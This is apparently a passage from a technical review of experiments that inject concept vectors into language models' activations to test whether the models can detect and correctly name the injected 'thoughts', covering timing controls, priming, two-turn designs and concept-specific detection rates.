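A yes-bias would be such a side route, so their argument holds only for models that pass the control questions. It fails for Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector raised "yes" equally for every question. The location task is a better test for that model, but it also has a possible shortcut. An altered token may simply attract more attention than its neighbors, and the model may copy the label next to it. Such a report would still depend on the altered state, so it wouldn't be causal bypassing, but the mechanism would be as simple as the alarm that Singh and colleagues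 imagine, which goes off whenever an activation is too large. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length almost never led to a correct location, so any such alarm must respond to more than size.

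## Checking that noticing comes before the output reveals the concept

The internality criterion excludes reports that the model could have inferred from reading its own answer. If the vector is active while the model writes, a word like "bread" may appear in the answer and reveal the injection, so experimenters have to show that the model noticed the injection before any such word appeared.

### Why the opening words matter

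Each token of the answer depends on the prompt, the tokens already written and the injected vector. With $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the vector and $y_k$ for the $k$th token of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x, v) = P(y_1 \mid x, v)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, v) \cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, v)$$

When the model produces the first token of its answer, there are no earlier answer tokens to influence it. The prompt is also the same on injected and control trials, so if "Yes" is more probable as the first word on injected trials, the difference must come from the activations. From the second token on, the vector can also affect the answer through the tokens already written.

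When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 began its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and mentioned constellations only in the next sentence. When it wrote "Yes", the conversation contained nothing about stars. Lindsey infers from answers like this that the detection must happen inside the model.

In the "amphitheaters" answer, the output revealed the concept before Opus 4.1 reported noticing it. The model first denied detecting a thought and said otherwise only after the word had appeared in a remark about its mental state. It then said that the word "appeared in my mind in an unusual way", but by then the word was already in the answer, where any reader could see that it was out of place.

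The late injection layer helps explain this order, because it left the model little computation to register the change before it produced the word. Once the word is part of the text, it passes through every layer, as a word from the user would, so the model can use all of them to work out that "amphitheaters" doesn't belong there.

The vector might still have contributed to the correction, because it was active the whole time. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same text, up to and including "amphitheaters", without an injection and letting it continue. If the model also stopped and reported an injected thought, reading the text would be enough to explain the correction.

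Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar test in which they replaced the model's "Ok." with a stray "Bread." On its own, the stray word caused no false detections. When they also injected the concept, it raised the detection rate by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 7.8 in Llama 3.1 405B.

### Which published rates have this protection

Lindsey's rule that the concept can't come before the claim also applies to the hit rates in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, but not to its detection rates. For those, the judge uses a separate prompt and checks only whether a coherent answer includes a claim to have noticed an unusual or injected thought. An answer like "amphitheaters" could therefore count as a detection without counting as a hit. Lederman and Mahowald also accept late claims as detections. The detection rates in either study could include answers in which the model noticed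 the concept only after it appeared in the output, and other evidence is needed to show how common this is.

Some of that evidence comes from how much one can predict from the first token. For one set of experiments, Macar and colleagues needed detection rates under many different interventions and didn't want to generate full answers each time. They used their 50,000 existing answers from Gemma-3-27B to work out, for each possible first token $t$, the share $r_t$ of answers starting with it that went on to claim a detection. They could then estimate the detection rate from the model's probabilities for the first token alone:

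$$P(\text{detection}) \approx \sum_t P(t)\, r_t$$

Suppose answers that start with "Yes" always claim a detection, answers that start with "Oh" do so 80% of the time, and answers that start with "No" do so 1% of the time. If the probabilities of these three tokens are 20%, 10% and 70%, the estimated probability of a claimed detection is $0.20 + 0.08 + 0.007$, or about 29%. The shortcut is only useful if the first token is a good predictor of whether the answer will claim a detection.

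Gemma's answer to an injection of "chocolate" starts, "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." It mentions chocolate much later, so it passes the rule about order, which checks only for the concept. But the exclamation before "Yes" already makes "no" an unlikely continuation. Something internal must have produced the "Oh", because no output came before it, but that could have been a general push toward excitement rather than a sign that the model had noticed anything.

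Macar and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Injections do activate components in Gemma that respond to surprised interjections and promote "yes". But detection barely changed when they reset the 200 components that most promote "yes" to their values on control trials. They did this at the last token of the prompt, before Gemma had written anything. At the same token, resetting components that promote "no" removed most of the detections, so much of what determines the answer is already in place by then.

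### "Yes" as a way of getting to the word

Even an answer that opens with "yes" may not show that the model noticed the injection. The vector may incline the model to talk about bread before it has written anything, and this could influence how it begins. In the standard prompt, "no" more or less ends the conversation, while "yes" leads to the question of what the thought is about, where "bread" is a good answer. A model that picks its first word partly for what it can say afterwards might therefore say "yes" without having detected anything, and its answer would look the same as a correct detection.

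To test this, Lindsey added an alternative to the end of the prompt: "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." The model can now talk about bread whether or not it reports an injection. If an urge to mention bread explained the hits, many of them should turn into denials followed by remarks about bread. Instead, Opus 4.1 detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual 20%, and its answers were much like those to the original prompt.

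This is reassuring but not decisive. Nine detections in 50 trials have a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%, and we would expect roughly 10% if the urge to mention the concept explained every detection and the model now acted on it by saying "yes" only half of the time. The new sentence rules out that the model says "yes" because it has no other way to mention bread, but the model can still say "yes" to mention it and has no reason to avoid doing so.

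Macar and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B on the free-choice prompt and on a stricter one that rewards the model for detecting an injection but penalizes it for mentioning any concept. Because the penalty applies even after a "yes", a model that is merely inclined to say the word has no reason to claim a detection. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates on both prompts. They had no false positives, even though a reward for detection might have encouraged them to claim one on every trial.

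The penalty exists only in the prompt, so the test depends on the models acting as if it were real. One could check this by counting how often they named a concept anyway. A hit requires naming the concept, so this prompt can't produce hits and can test only detection.

Qwen's mistakes are another problem for the urge explanation. If Qwen answered "yes" to an injected "bread" vector because that answer leads to the word "bread", it should then output "bread". But when it names the wrong concept, it usually outputs "apple".

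### Stopping the injection before the answer

Lederman and Mahowald repeated their experiment on Qwen but stopped the injection at the last token of the user's message. The answer's tokens no longer received the vector, although they could still attend to earlier tokens that had.

Turning the vector off during the answer hardly changed detection. The difference was not significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75. At most other layers, continuous injection gave slightly more detections, and at layer 80 it gave slightly fewer (2.4% against 3.6%). Turning the vector off had a much larger effect on how often Qwen mentioned the concept. For injections at layers 50 to 90, mentions fell significantly, and the drop was large at many of these layers.

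At the later layers, Qwen didn't detect fewer injections when its answers mentioned the concept less often. Most of the detections there must therefore have come from something other than Qwen reading its own answers.

At layers 20 to 40, though, stopping the injection made no significant difference to the mentions either. The comparison therefore can't rule out the reading route at these layers, which include those where Qwen's reports about itself differ most clearly from its answers to the control questions. This finding also complicates Lederman and Mahowald's interpretation. They argue that the model doesn't settle on a name when it detects the injection, and that continued steering produces the name later. This fits the later layers well, but at the earlier ones, whatever leads Qwen to mention the concept seems to be in place by the end of the prompt.

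Singh and colleagues also kept the vector out of the answer for most of their models, because injecting it there made the output unintelligible. They added it only to the closing words of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and the model's first token was its choice among the options. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B hadn't written anything before choosing, so they couldn't have been reacting to their own text when they reproduced Lindsey's pattern. For Gemma-3-27B, the researchers left the vector on throughout, because injecting into the prompt alone didn't affect its answers, even to a neutral request like "tell me something".

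### How far into the answer the name appears

For Qwen's early layers, the best evidence is where in the answer the model names a concept. Lederman and Mahowald ran four more rounds of trials at layers 20, 25, 30 and 35 with strengths of 5 and 6, this time with the vector on while the model answered. They counted the words before the model named a concept.

Wrong names appeared at about word 12 on average, whether the model said "apple" or something else. This is about as early as a name can appear in a full sentence. For example, "apples" is the twelfth word of "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The injected thought is about apples." Correct names appeared later, and the delay grew with the injection layer, from an average of about word 15 at layer 20 to about word 43 at layer 35.

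To compare this with the timing of detection, they took 2,915 coherent answers from layer 35 at strength 6 and had a grader judge each one after every word. The grader said whether the answer so far definitely claimed a detection, definitely denied one, or was not yet clear, and did the same for the name. In many answers, the verdict on detection was clear from the first token. Wrong names came next, and right names came last.

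Qwen usually commits to a verdict on detection well before it correctly names the concept. The grader can only identify when the text makes the verdict clear, and the model may have committed to it earlier. When the verdict took a few words to emerge, this check can't rule out an earlier hint at the concept that stops short of naming it, like Gemma's "oh wow".

Lederman and Mahowald think that Qwen says "apple" by default unless the steering is strong enough to push it toward something else, which takes time. The delay also makes a correct name weaker evidence, because by word 43 the model has written several sentences with the vector on, and these may contain clues. When Gemma is injected with "garlic", for example, it first claims to detect something "incredibly pungent" and only afterwards says that the thought is about garlic. A reader could make a decent guess at "garlic" from "pungent".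 An early "yes" therefore answers the objection that the model detected the injection by reading its own output, but it doesn't rule out that the model got the name that way. Separate tests are needed to tell whether the model reads the name from its activations or guesses it.

### Injecting only into earlier text

All of these designs inject the vector into the question itself, so the model is under its influence while it reads what the experimenter wants to know. *Latent Introspection* separates the two by splitting the conversation into two turns. The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and an experiment runs as follows:

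1. The researcher's first message explains the setup, and a preset reply from the model follows. While the model processes this text, the vector is on at layers 21 to 42 of 64.
2. The researchers turn the vector off.
3. A second message asks, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?"
4. The researchers write the start of the answer, "The answer is", and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

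The model writes nothing while the vector is active, and the vector is removed before the model reads the question. The text is the same on injected and control trials. In the first message, the model reads that half of the trials are controls and then that a concept has been injected, even on control trials.

Any trace of it must therefore come from stored computations. For attention, the model computes two vectors at every token and layer, a key and a value. The key helps to determine how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value is the information they receive from it. The software saves the keys and values in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. Suppose the injection ends at token $m$. In simplified form, a later token $i$ receives

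$$\sum_{j \le m} a_{ij}\, \tilde{u}_j \; + \sum_{m < j \le i} a_{ij}\, u_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, $u_j$ is an ordinary stored value, and $\tilde{u}_j$ is a value from the injected part of the conversation. The researchers change nothing in the second sum. The tokens there can differ from those on a control trial only because of what they have picked up from the first $m$ tokens.

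With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the first message also included a document on how models can access their earlier computations, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. So the model can use the stored traces to answer the question, at least when the prompt includes such a document.

The design rules out reading the output, but stored traces could still bias the model toward "yes". The researchers therefore asked control questions in the second turn. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. It changed by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and with some prompts it changed more on these than on the detection question. The detection question's increase of 39.1 points with the document is larger than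 any of these changes, but some of it could have the same cause. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors.

In Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words, injecting the matching vector before the word made Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting the vector afterwards, into the question, had no similar effect. This also suggests that the answer depends on stored computations from before the word, not just on whether the concept is active when the model answers.

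### What an early "yes" leaves open

An injection can thus lead to a correct "yes" before the model has written anything, and even after the vector is gone. This shows that there is an internal route from the injection to the answer, but it's much harder to determine what information passes through it.

Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem for the two-turn design. They find it striking that stored computations keep information about which concept was injected, but point out that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognizing them. An ordinary paragraph about baking at the start of a conversation would also make words like "dough" more likely for some time afterwards, but that wouldn't show that the model had noticed itself thinking about bread.

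*Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. It claims only that the injected representation persists and that later processing reads it to answer the question. It says that none of its results requires a process that represents the model's state as a state. Another of its prompts asks whether some concept seems "particularly salient" at the moment, and a lingering trace of the concept could produce a "yes" without any further step. The question about an injected thought is harder to answer this way, because a trace of a concept such as bread contains no information about injections.

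Singh and colleagues explain what would be missing by comparing a language model to a computer program. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a program with a feature called reflection can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A language model always uses its activations, but it may or may not also represent them in this second way. The timing of its answer can't settle this, because Singh and colleagues' simple alarm for large activations would also produce a "yes" at the first token, before there is any output to read.

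Singh and colleagues would accept a dissociation as a sign, meaning evidence that the process behind the report is separable from the processing of the concept itself. If researchers could switch off the report of an injected thought about bread while bread still influenced the model in the usual way, that would suggest a separate process for monitoring. Finding such a process requires looking inside the model, and Singh and colleagues cite the work of Macar and colleagues on Gemma as a first step.

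## Testing whether the model reads the concept or guesses it

A hit requires the model to claim detection and name the concept correctly. The injection makes the concept more likely to appear in whatever the model writes, so the correct name is not necessarily the stronger evidence, even though a model could get a yes-or-no question right by luck and would hardly ever guess "dirigibles".

### What steering adds to the name

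Suppose a model has written "The thought is about" and, without an injection, would continue with "bread" 0.1% of the time. If the vector raises the logit for "bread" by 7 and leaves the other logits alone, the odds of that word go up by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, and its probability rises to 52%. The vector would raise the logit by the same amount in any other sentence with room for a noun. The model can therefore name the concept without detecting anything about its own state, which is why Lindsey thinks the thing to explain is how it detects the injection, not how it names the concept.

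Gemma-3-27B can name injected concepts that it would not have reported noticing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the model with 100 concepts, and it detected 39.5% of injections when it answered freely. When the researchers started its answer with a claim of detection and left only the name to fill in, it named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time.

A model can also report an injected thought when the vector has no obvious meaning. Lindsey injected random vectors and concept vectors multiplied by −1, and on some trials the model still reported a thought, naming it as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" or "awareness", among others. Lindsey found no pattern in these names and suspects the model made them up, but says the detection itself may have been genuine.

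### Apples

Mistakes can help show whether the model reads the concept or guesses it. If the injected concept is "bread", a model that partly recognized it might output "cake" or "flour", while a model that detected only an anomaly would have to guess from words it tends to produce anyway.

Lederman and Mahowald collected the answers in which a model claimed detection but named the wrong concept. Qwen3-235B gave 4,733 such answers, of which 3,542 (74.8%) named "apple" and 6.0% named "dog", the second most common. "Apple" was also the most common wrong name from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. "Apple" makes up about 0.003% of the words in a standard collection of subtitles.

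Models also say "apple" when no concept has been injected, as the helpful-only version of Opus 4 did on control trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues produced the same error in Gemma-3-27B. They found a direction in its activations that shifts its answer to the detection question from "no" to "yes", and added it on trials without a concept. At one strength, Gemma then claimed to detect an injected thought 83% of the time and gave names such as "apple" and "happiness". So when Qwen correctly detects an injection and calls it "apple", it is using the kind of name that models also give when no concept has been injected.

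Qwen's "apple" answers are also concentrated where the evidence that it detects injections is strongest. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, "apple" accounts for more than 85% of its wrong answers about which concept was injected.

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether "apple" is a default word by giving both models short requests without any injection and measuring the probability of "apple" as the first word of the reply. For Qwen, the probability is 97% with "Name a word", 35% with "Name a noun, any noun", and 2% with "Name the first word that comes to mind", where the most likely word is "Sun". So "apple" is a default for Qwen only with some wordings.

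Llama doesn't fit this explanation. Its most common wrong name is "apple", but when it is asked to name a word, its most likely answer is "Cloud", and when it is asked for a noun, "Mountain". "Apple" has a probability of 0.01% or less in both cases. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may somehow make "apple" more likely, but they leave the question open. One could investigate this by starting each model's response with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" on a control trial and checking how the model continues.

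The other wrong names follow a pattern too. Psychologists have rated thousands of English words for concreteness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and pleasantness, from 1 to 9. Leaving out "apple", Qwen's wrong names averaged 4.06 for concreteness and 6.59 for pleasantness, compared with 3.70 and 5.79 for the injected concepts. Llama's wrong names were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and more common. These differences are small to moderate, but in each case the wrong names are closer to the kind of word that comes to mind easily.

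The argument is complicated by the grading, because the wrong names are unrelated to the injected concepts partly as a result of Lederman and Mahowald's lenient judge. It should have counted "cake" for "bread" as correct, so few near misses would be left among the wrong names.

The argument still holds because the near misses must then be among the correct names, which are few. When the injection is at layer 30, Qwen reports detecting 53.9% of injections, but it gives a correct or related name in less than 14% of its usable answers. Most of its detections at that layer therefore come with an unrelated name or no name.

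### A stray word in place of "Ok."

When a model names the wrong concepts, its errors can show that it often reports a detection without identifying the concept. Detection and naming could still be a single process that produces a clear signal on some trials and a faint one on others. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for something that would change detection much more than naming, or vice versa.

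The researchers replaced the model's preset "Ok." with the name of the concept they then injected, such as "Bread." Psychologists call this priming, where exposure to a word makes it easier to produce later. Without an injection, the preset word caused no false positives.

The table gives the layer with the largest gain for each measure.

| Model | Measure | Layer | With "Ok." | With the concept word | Gain in points |
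|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Correct naming | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Correct naming | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 |

Priming raised the naming rate by more percentage points than the detection rate at every layer in both models. In Qwen at layer 35, it almost quadrupled the rate of correct naming. At layer 85, it lowered detection slightly, from 3.6% to 1.6%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect the injection internally and then work out the concept by other means, such as looking for a clue in the text.

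The result is clearer for Qwen than for Llama, whose largest gains differ by only 1.5 points. The experiment shows only that a model *can* take the name from the text when the text provides one. The text in the ordinary experiment has no such clue, so a model that names "bread" there must be getting the word from somewhere else.

A mismatched word would make the test more informative. If the reply says "Volcanoes." while the vector stands for bread, a model that looks for clues in the text should name volcanoes, while a model that can read the concept should name bread. The experimenter would have to turn the vector off before the model answers, because steering would also make it more likely to say "bread".

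### The content-agnostic hypothesis

Lederman and Mahowald conclude from these results that detection is content-agnostic. The "yes" comes from a real internal signal, but that signal contains little or no information about what was unusual. On this view, the name comes either from a default guess such as "apple" or from the injected vector steering the output, which would also explain why Qwen's correct names appear later in its answers than its wrong ones.

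Lederman and Mahowald compare the hypothesis to an influential account of human self-report by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people could say what they had decided, but often missed the factors that had influenced them when they explained why. They argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Lederman and Mahowald think the models are similar because they really are sensitive to something unusual in their processing, but make up an account of it afterwards.

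The parallel is fairly loose. The people in those studies knew what they had decided but were wrong about why. Qwen does more or less the reverse, correctly reporting that something has interfered with its processing but misidentifying the concept. In both cases, a fluent and confident explanation takes the place of missing information.

Singh and colleagues see this argument and their own as addressing different steps in the same process. Lederman and Mahowald separate detection from naming, while Singh and colleagues ask what detection itself consists of. That question would remain open even if a model named every concept correctly.

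Macar and colleagues found largely separate circuits for detection and naming in Gemma, but some components that feed into detection respond to particular kinds of concept. Detection may therefore start from information about the concept's content, even if that information doesn't reach the naming circuit.

### Choosing from nine concepts

The main evidence that a model retains the injected content comes from *Latent Introspection*, whose two-turn design removes the vector before the model is asked about it. The researchers tell Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that they may have injected one of nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming or music. The model has to answer with a number from a numbered list of these concepts and the option "no injection".

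The list appears in a new random order each time, so "bread" might be number 2 on one trial and number 7 on the next. This rules out the simplest explanation by steering, because a vector that makes the word "bread" more likely should not also make the digit 7 more likely. To choose the right digit, the model has to connect some trace of the injection with an item on the list.

The researchers measure success in bits of mutual information, which states how much one can learn about the injected concept from the model's answer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly. Three such questions are enough to pick one of eight equally likely concepts, because $2^3 = 8$. Nine concepts need slightly more, $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and this is the highest possible score. With $c$ for the injected concept and $a$ for the answer, the formula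 is

$$I = \sum_{c,\,a} P(c, a) \log_2 \frac{P(c, a)}{P(c)\,P(a)}$$

If the answers don't depend on the concept, then $P(c, a) = P(c)P(a)$, every logarithm is zero, and the score is 0 bits. A model that always answered "programming" would be right on one trial in nine and still score 0. If a model could tell which of three groups of three concepts contained the injected one, and then guessed within that group, it would be right a third of the time and score $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

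The score measures how much the answers depend on the concept, not whether they are correct. A model that always gave the same wrong answer for each concept, and a different one for every concept, such as "fear" for love and "love" for fear, would never be right but would score the full 3.17 bits.

The score was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt that describes the injection, and 1.05 bits when the prompt also included the document on how models can access their earlier computations. At 1.05 bits, seeing the model's answer narrows nine equally likely concepts to the equivalent of four or five. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing the nine to about three, and the worst still reached 0.52. In smaller runs with two larger models, the best scores were 0.92 bits for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.19 for Qwen2.5-72B.

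These scores come from a few concepts. With the prompt that gave 1.05 bits, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept, and "truth" 95.6% of the time. The rate was 38.9% for "love" and under 12% for each of the other six concepts. The model almost never chose "cats" or "bread". The average over all nine concepts is about 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

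"Programming" and "truth" also make up three quarters of the model's answers across all the injections, so they look a little like default answers, as apples were for Qwen3-235B. The model was built for writing code, which might explain "programming". But a fixed default would score 0 bits, and these answers change with the injection. The model chose "truth" about three times as often when that concept was injected as it did on average.

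The scores also come from digits that the researchers read with the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's written answers. The information peaks at that layer and drops sharply in the last layers, so a person who read only the answers would usually learn less about the concept than the scores suggest.

### Information the model has but may not recognize

A model can't pick one concept out of nine from a content-free alarm, so the result shows that some information about the concept survives. But Lederman and Mahowald's objection to the two-turn design applies here too. The process that produces the "yes" may not have access to that information.

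The stored computations from the first part of the conversation still contain something related to truth. When the model reads the list, it could choose "truth" because that item fits those computations better than the other items do. It might make the same choice if asked which item goes best with the conversation so far. In that case, the model would be using information about the injection without treating it as information about its own state.

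*Latent Introspection* agrees that a signal that something is unusual, without any information about what it is, could combine with a lingering trace of the concept to produce both the "yes" and the correct digit.

One result suggests a closer connection between detection and naming. Across the 24 prompts, those that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more sensitive to the injection also tended to raise the mutual information (correlation 0.68), as one would expect if both drew on the same ability. But neither of the larger models showed a significant correlation, and detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the highest mutual information. At least with that prompt, the model retained information about the concept without being able to report whether there had been an injection.

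### What would separate the two views

If the injection only steers the model toward saying the concept's name, the model should name the concept no more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked a neutral question under the same injection. If the model reads the concept, the question about injected thoughts should make it name the concept more often.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made this comparison with vision-language models and a blank gray image. The neutral prompt doesn't mention injections and asks for "the first single word that comes to your mind". In the table, correctly naming the concept in answer to the injection question counts only if the model also claimed to detect an injection and didn't claim to see the concept in the image.

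| Model | Detects the injection | Names it when asked about thoughts | Names it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Gemma names the concept more than nine times as often when the question is about thoughts, and it does so in most of the trials where it detects anything. This is the best evidence against the content-agnostic hypothesis as a general account. Qwen3-VL-8B fits the hypothesis, since it reports most injections but names the concept even less often than steering alone would lead it to. The low rate for Qwen3.5-4B is weaker evidence, because a model that hardly ever claims a detection can't score many correct names. Models may differ in whether they detect which concept was injected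 or only that something was.

A weakness of Gemma's result is that the two prompts ask for different kinds of word. A request for the first word that comes to mind has habitual answers, like Qwen3-235B's "Sun", which the vector has to outweigh. A request to name an injected thought has no habitual answer beyond "none", so the same vector may have more influence. A closer comparison would be to tell the model that the researcher has written down a secret word and ask it to guess what it is. If Gemma still named the concept much more often as an injected thought than as the secret word, steering would not explain the difference well.

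Mutual information could also improve the analysis of wrong names. If the model detects an injection without detecting anything about the concept's content, the wrong names should have the same distribution for every injected concept, so the mutual information between wrong name and injected concept should be about 0 bits. The judge would have to accept only exact names as correct, so that near misses stay in the sample of wrong names.

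The most demanding test would give the model two concepts, one injected and one from a text, and ask it which was which. An experimenter could inject "bread" while the model reads a paragraph about cats, turn the vector off, and then ask the model to identify the injected concept and the paragraph's topic by number from a shuffled list. Both concepts would leave traces, so a model that picked whatever fit the conversation would confuse them.

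Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures, but left the vector on while the model answered. They measured how often Gemma detected and named the injected concept without claiming to see it. At layer 37, this rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object. At layer 33, Gemma correctly named both the object and the injected concept in 9% of trials. In one of these, it said that it saw a laptop and that the injected thought was "airplane".

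Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures and named something it associated with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple or "loyalty" for a dog. So it can sometimes tell the two sources apart, but not reliably. Failures on such a test don't prove that detection lacks content, because a model could recognize a concept in its own activations and still be wrong about how it got there. Frequent success with the vector turned off, however, would be hard to explain by an alarm and a lingering trace.

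## Choosing which concepts to inject

Opus 4.1's hit rate of 20% is an average over Lindsey's 50 randomly chosen words. About ten of these are abstract, such as "secrecy" and "peace", and most of the others name physical things like trumpets, boulders and denim. Models detect some concepts far more easily than others, so a different list could have given a very different rate.

### Five categories of words

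To compare kinds of concept, Lindsey made five more lists of 50: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns, and verbs such as "whispering" and "sculpting". With vectors injected at the best layer and a strength of 2, Opus 4.1 detected and named some concepts from every list. It did best on the abstract nouns, which include "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". Lindsey had already seen signs of this with hand-made vectors like "all caps", when the model seemed best at noticing abstract concepts, especially those with some emotional charge.

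Fifty words per category is a small sample. If each word had one trial, two categories would have to differ by about 18 percentage points, for instance 40% against 22%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Singling out the best of five categories would require an even larger gap.

The method itself could also favor abstract nouns. A hit requires the model to name the concept or something closely related, and more words are closely related to "peace" (such as "harmony" and "calm") than to "Marie Curie". The baseline words are also mostly concrete, like "desks", "jackets" and "gondolas", so abstract nouns may lie further from their average. Their vectors would then be longer, and injecting them at a strength of 2 would change the activations more. But countries and famous people should also lie far from that average, and they didn't do best. Reporting detection and naming separately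 would help test the first explanation, and scaling all the vectors to the same length would help test the second.

### Vectors with no chosen meaning

An experimenter can also inject a vector that represents no particular concept, to test whether the model reacts to the size of the change or to its direction. Lindsey tried random vectors and found that Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors work best at strengths of 2 and 4.

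Geometry may explain why random vectors do so badly. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random vector typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any given direction, or about 1.4% for Gemma-3-27B's 5,376-dimensional activations. If a model detects injections by responding to certain directions, a random vector will barely change the activations along any of them, even at four times the usual strength. A model that responded only to the size of the change would detect random vectors as easily as concept vectors.

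Other models differ in how well they pass this test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected random vectors of the same relative strength as their concept vectors. Gemma-3-27B reported none of 150 random vectors, compared with 44.7% of concept vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 9.3% of random vectors and 61.3% of concept vectors. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, the rates were 21.3% and 30.0%, so most of its reports could be reactions to disturbance in general rather than to the injected concept.

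Models can also detect very strong random vectors. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tested whether a base model with 32 billion parameters could identify which of nine sentences had received a vector four times as long as a typical activation. Half of the vectors represented concepts and half were random, and the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even if it located every concept vector, it must have located about 79% of the random ones. The models that Zou and colleagues tested almost never located random vectors, but those models could answer "none", and the injection covered one token instead of a whole sentence.

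*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that these comparisons have a weakness, because two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. A model may fail to report a random vector simply because the vector hardly affects its computation. The paper's remedy is to adjust the random vector until it has as much impact as the concept vector, but this proved hard. The adjustment worked for one model and overshot for a second, and the other six had only the usual matching by length.

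Lindsey also multiplied the concept vectors by −1. At a strength of 4, these reversed vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones, although they have no obvious meaning. Because this result is a total over many concepts, the vectors that worked when reversed may not be the ones that worked normally. One would have to test the same vectors both ways to find out whether the model detects a change in either direction along a single line, such as the one for "bread".

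### 500 concepts in one model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the most detailed results per concept, having tested 500 concepts in Gemma-3-27B. The average detection rate was 38%, but rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% to 100%, and half were 30% or lower. The model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, though both are ordinary words for large outdoor objects.

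Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They chose the 32% threshold because a simple classifier could best separate the two groups of vectors there. The classifier sorted 75.6% of concepts correctly, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the threshold this way may have made that figure slightly too high.

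The concepts that Gemma detects most often tend to be concrete, vivid and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The ones it never detects include both abstract words like "karma" and "skepticism" and plain objects like pillows. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, so the two models seem to differ in which kinds of concepts they detect best.

Two larger models also differed in which concepts they detected most often. Lederman and Mahowald list the top ten for each model, and the two lists have no word in common. Qwen3-235B's list includes "effect", "statement", "editor" and "situation", while Llama 3.1 405B's includes "personality", "forest", "coincidence" and "success". The lack of overlap is only weak evidence of a difference between the models, because many concepts may have been nearly tied for the top places, but nothing in the lists suggests that some words are easy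 for every model to detect.

Within Gemma, the differences between concepts are stable. When Macar and colleagues changed the trial number in the prompt, detection rates shifted slightly but the ranking of concepts stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Concepts that Gemma detects often are also easier for it to name. When it claimed a detection, it named the concept correctly 66.1% of the time for concepts with detection rates of at least 90%, and 46.9% of the time for concepts with low rates. A list of easily detected words therefore raises the hit rate through both detection and naming.

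Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found large differences between concepts, using 150 names of objects that can be shown in a picture. They sampled five answers for each, and Gemma detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it, in 32.1% of the answers. If every concept had this chance of success, about 128 of the 150 should have succeeded at least once. Only 70 did. Gemma succeeded in more than two thirds of its answers for those 70 and in none for the other 80.

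### What the detected vectors have in common

To find out what distinguishes the concepts that Gemma detects, Macar and colleagues averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\text{often}} - \mu_{\text{rarely}}$$

This is the main direction, which seemed to run from vague uncertainty to factual knowledge. A concept vector's projection onto this direction has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the concept's detection rate.

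They also measured where ordinary prompts fall on this line. Prompts about concrete objects, coding and science lie at the positive end, along with the concepts that are often detected. Prompts about abstract concepts, self-correction and a language model's identity lie at the negative end. This is consistent with Gemma's better results with concrete words. It might also help explain why Gemma misses concepts that fit a conversation about a language model's mind.

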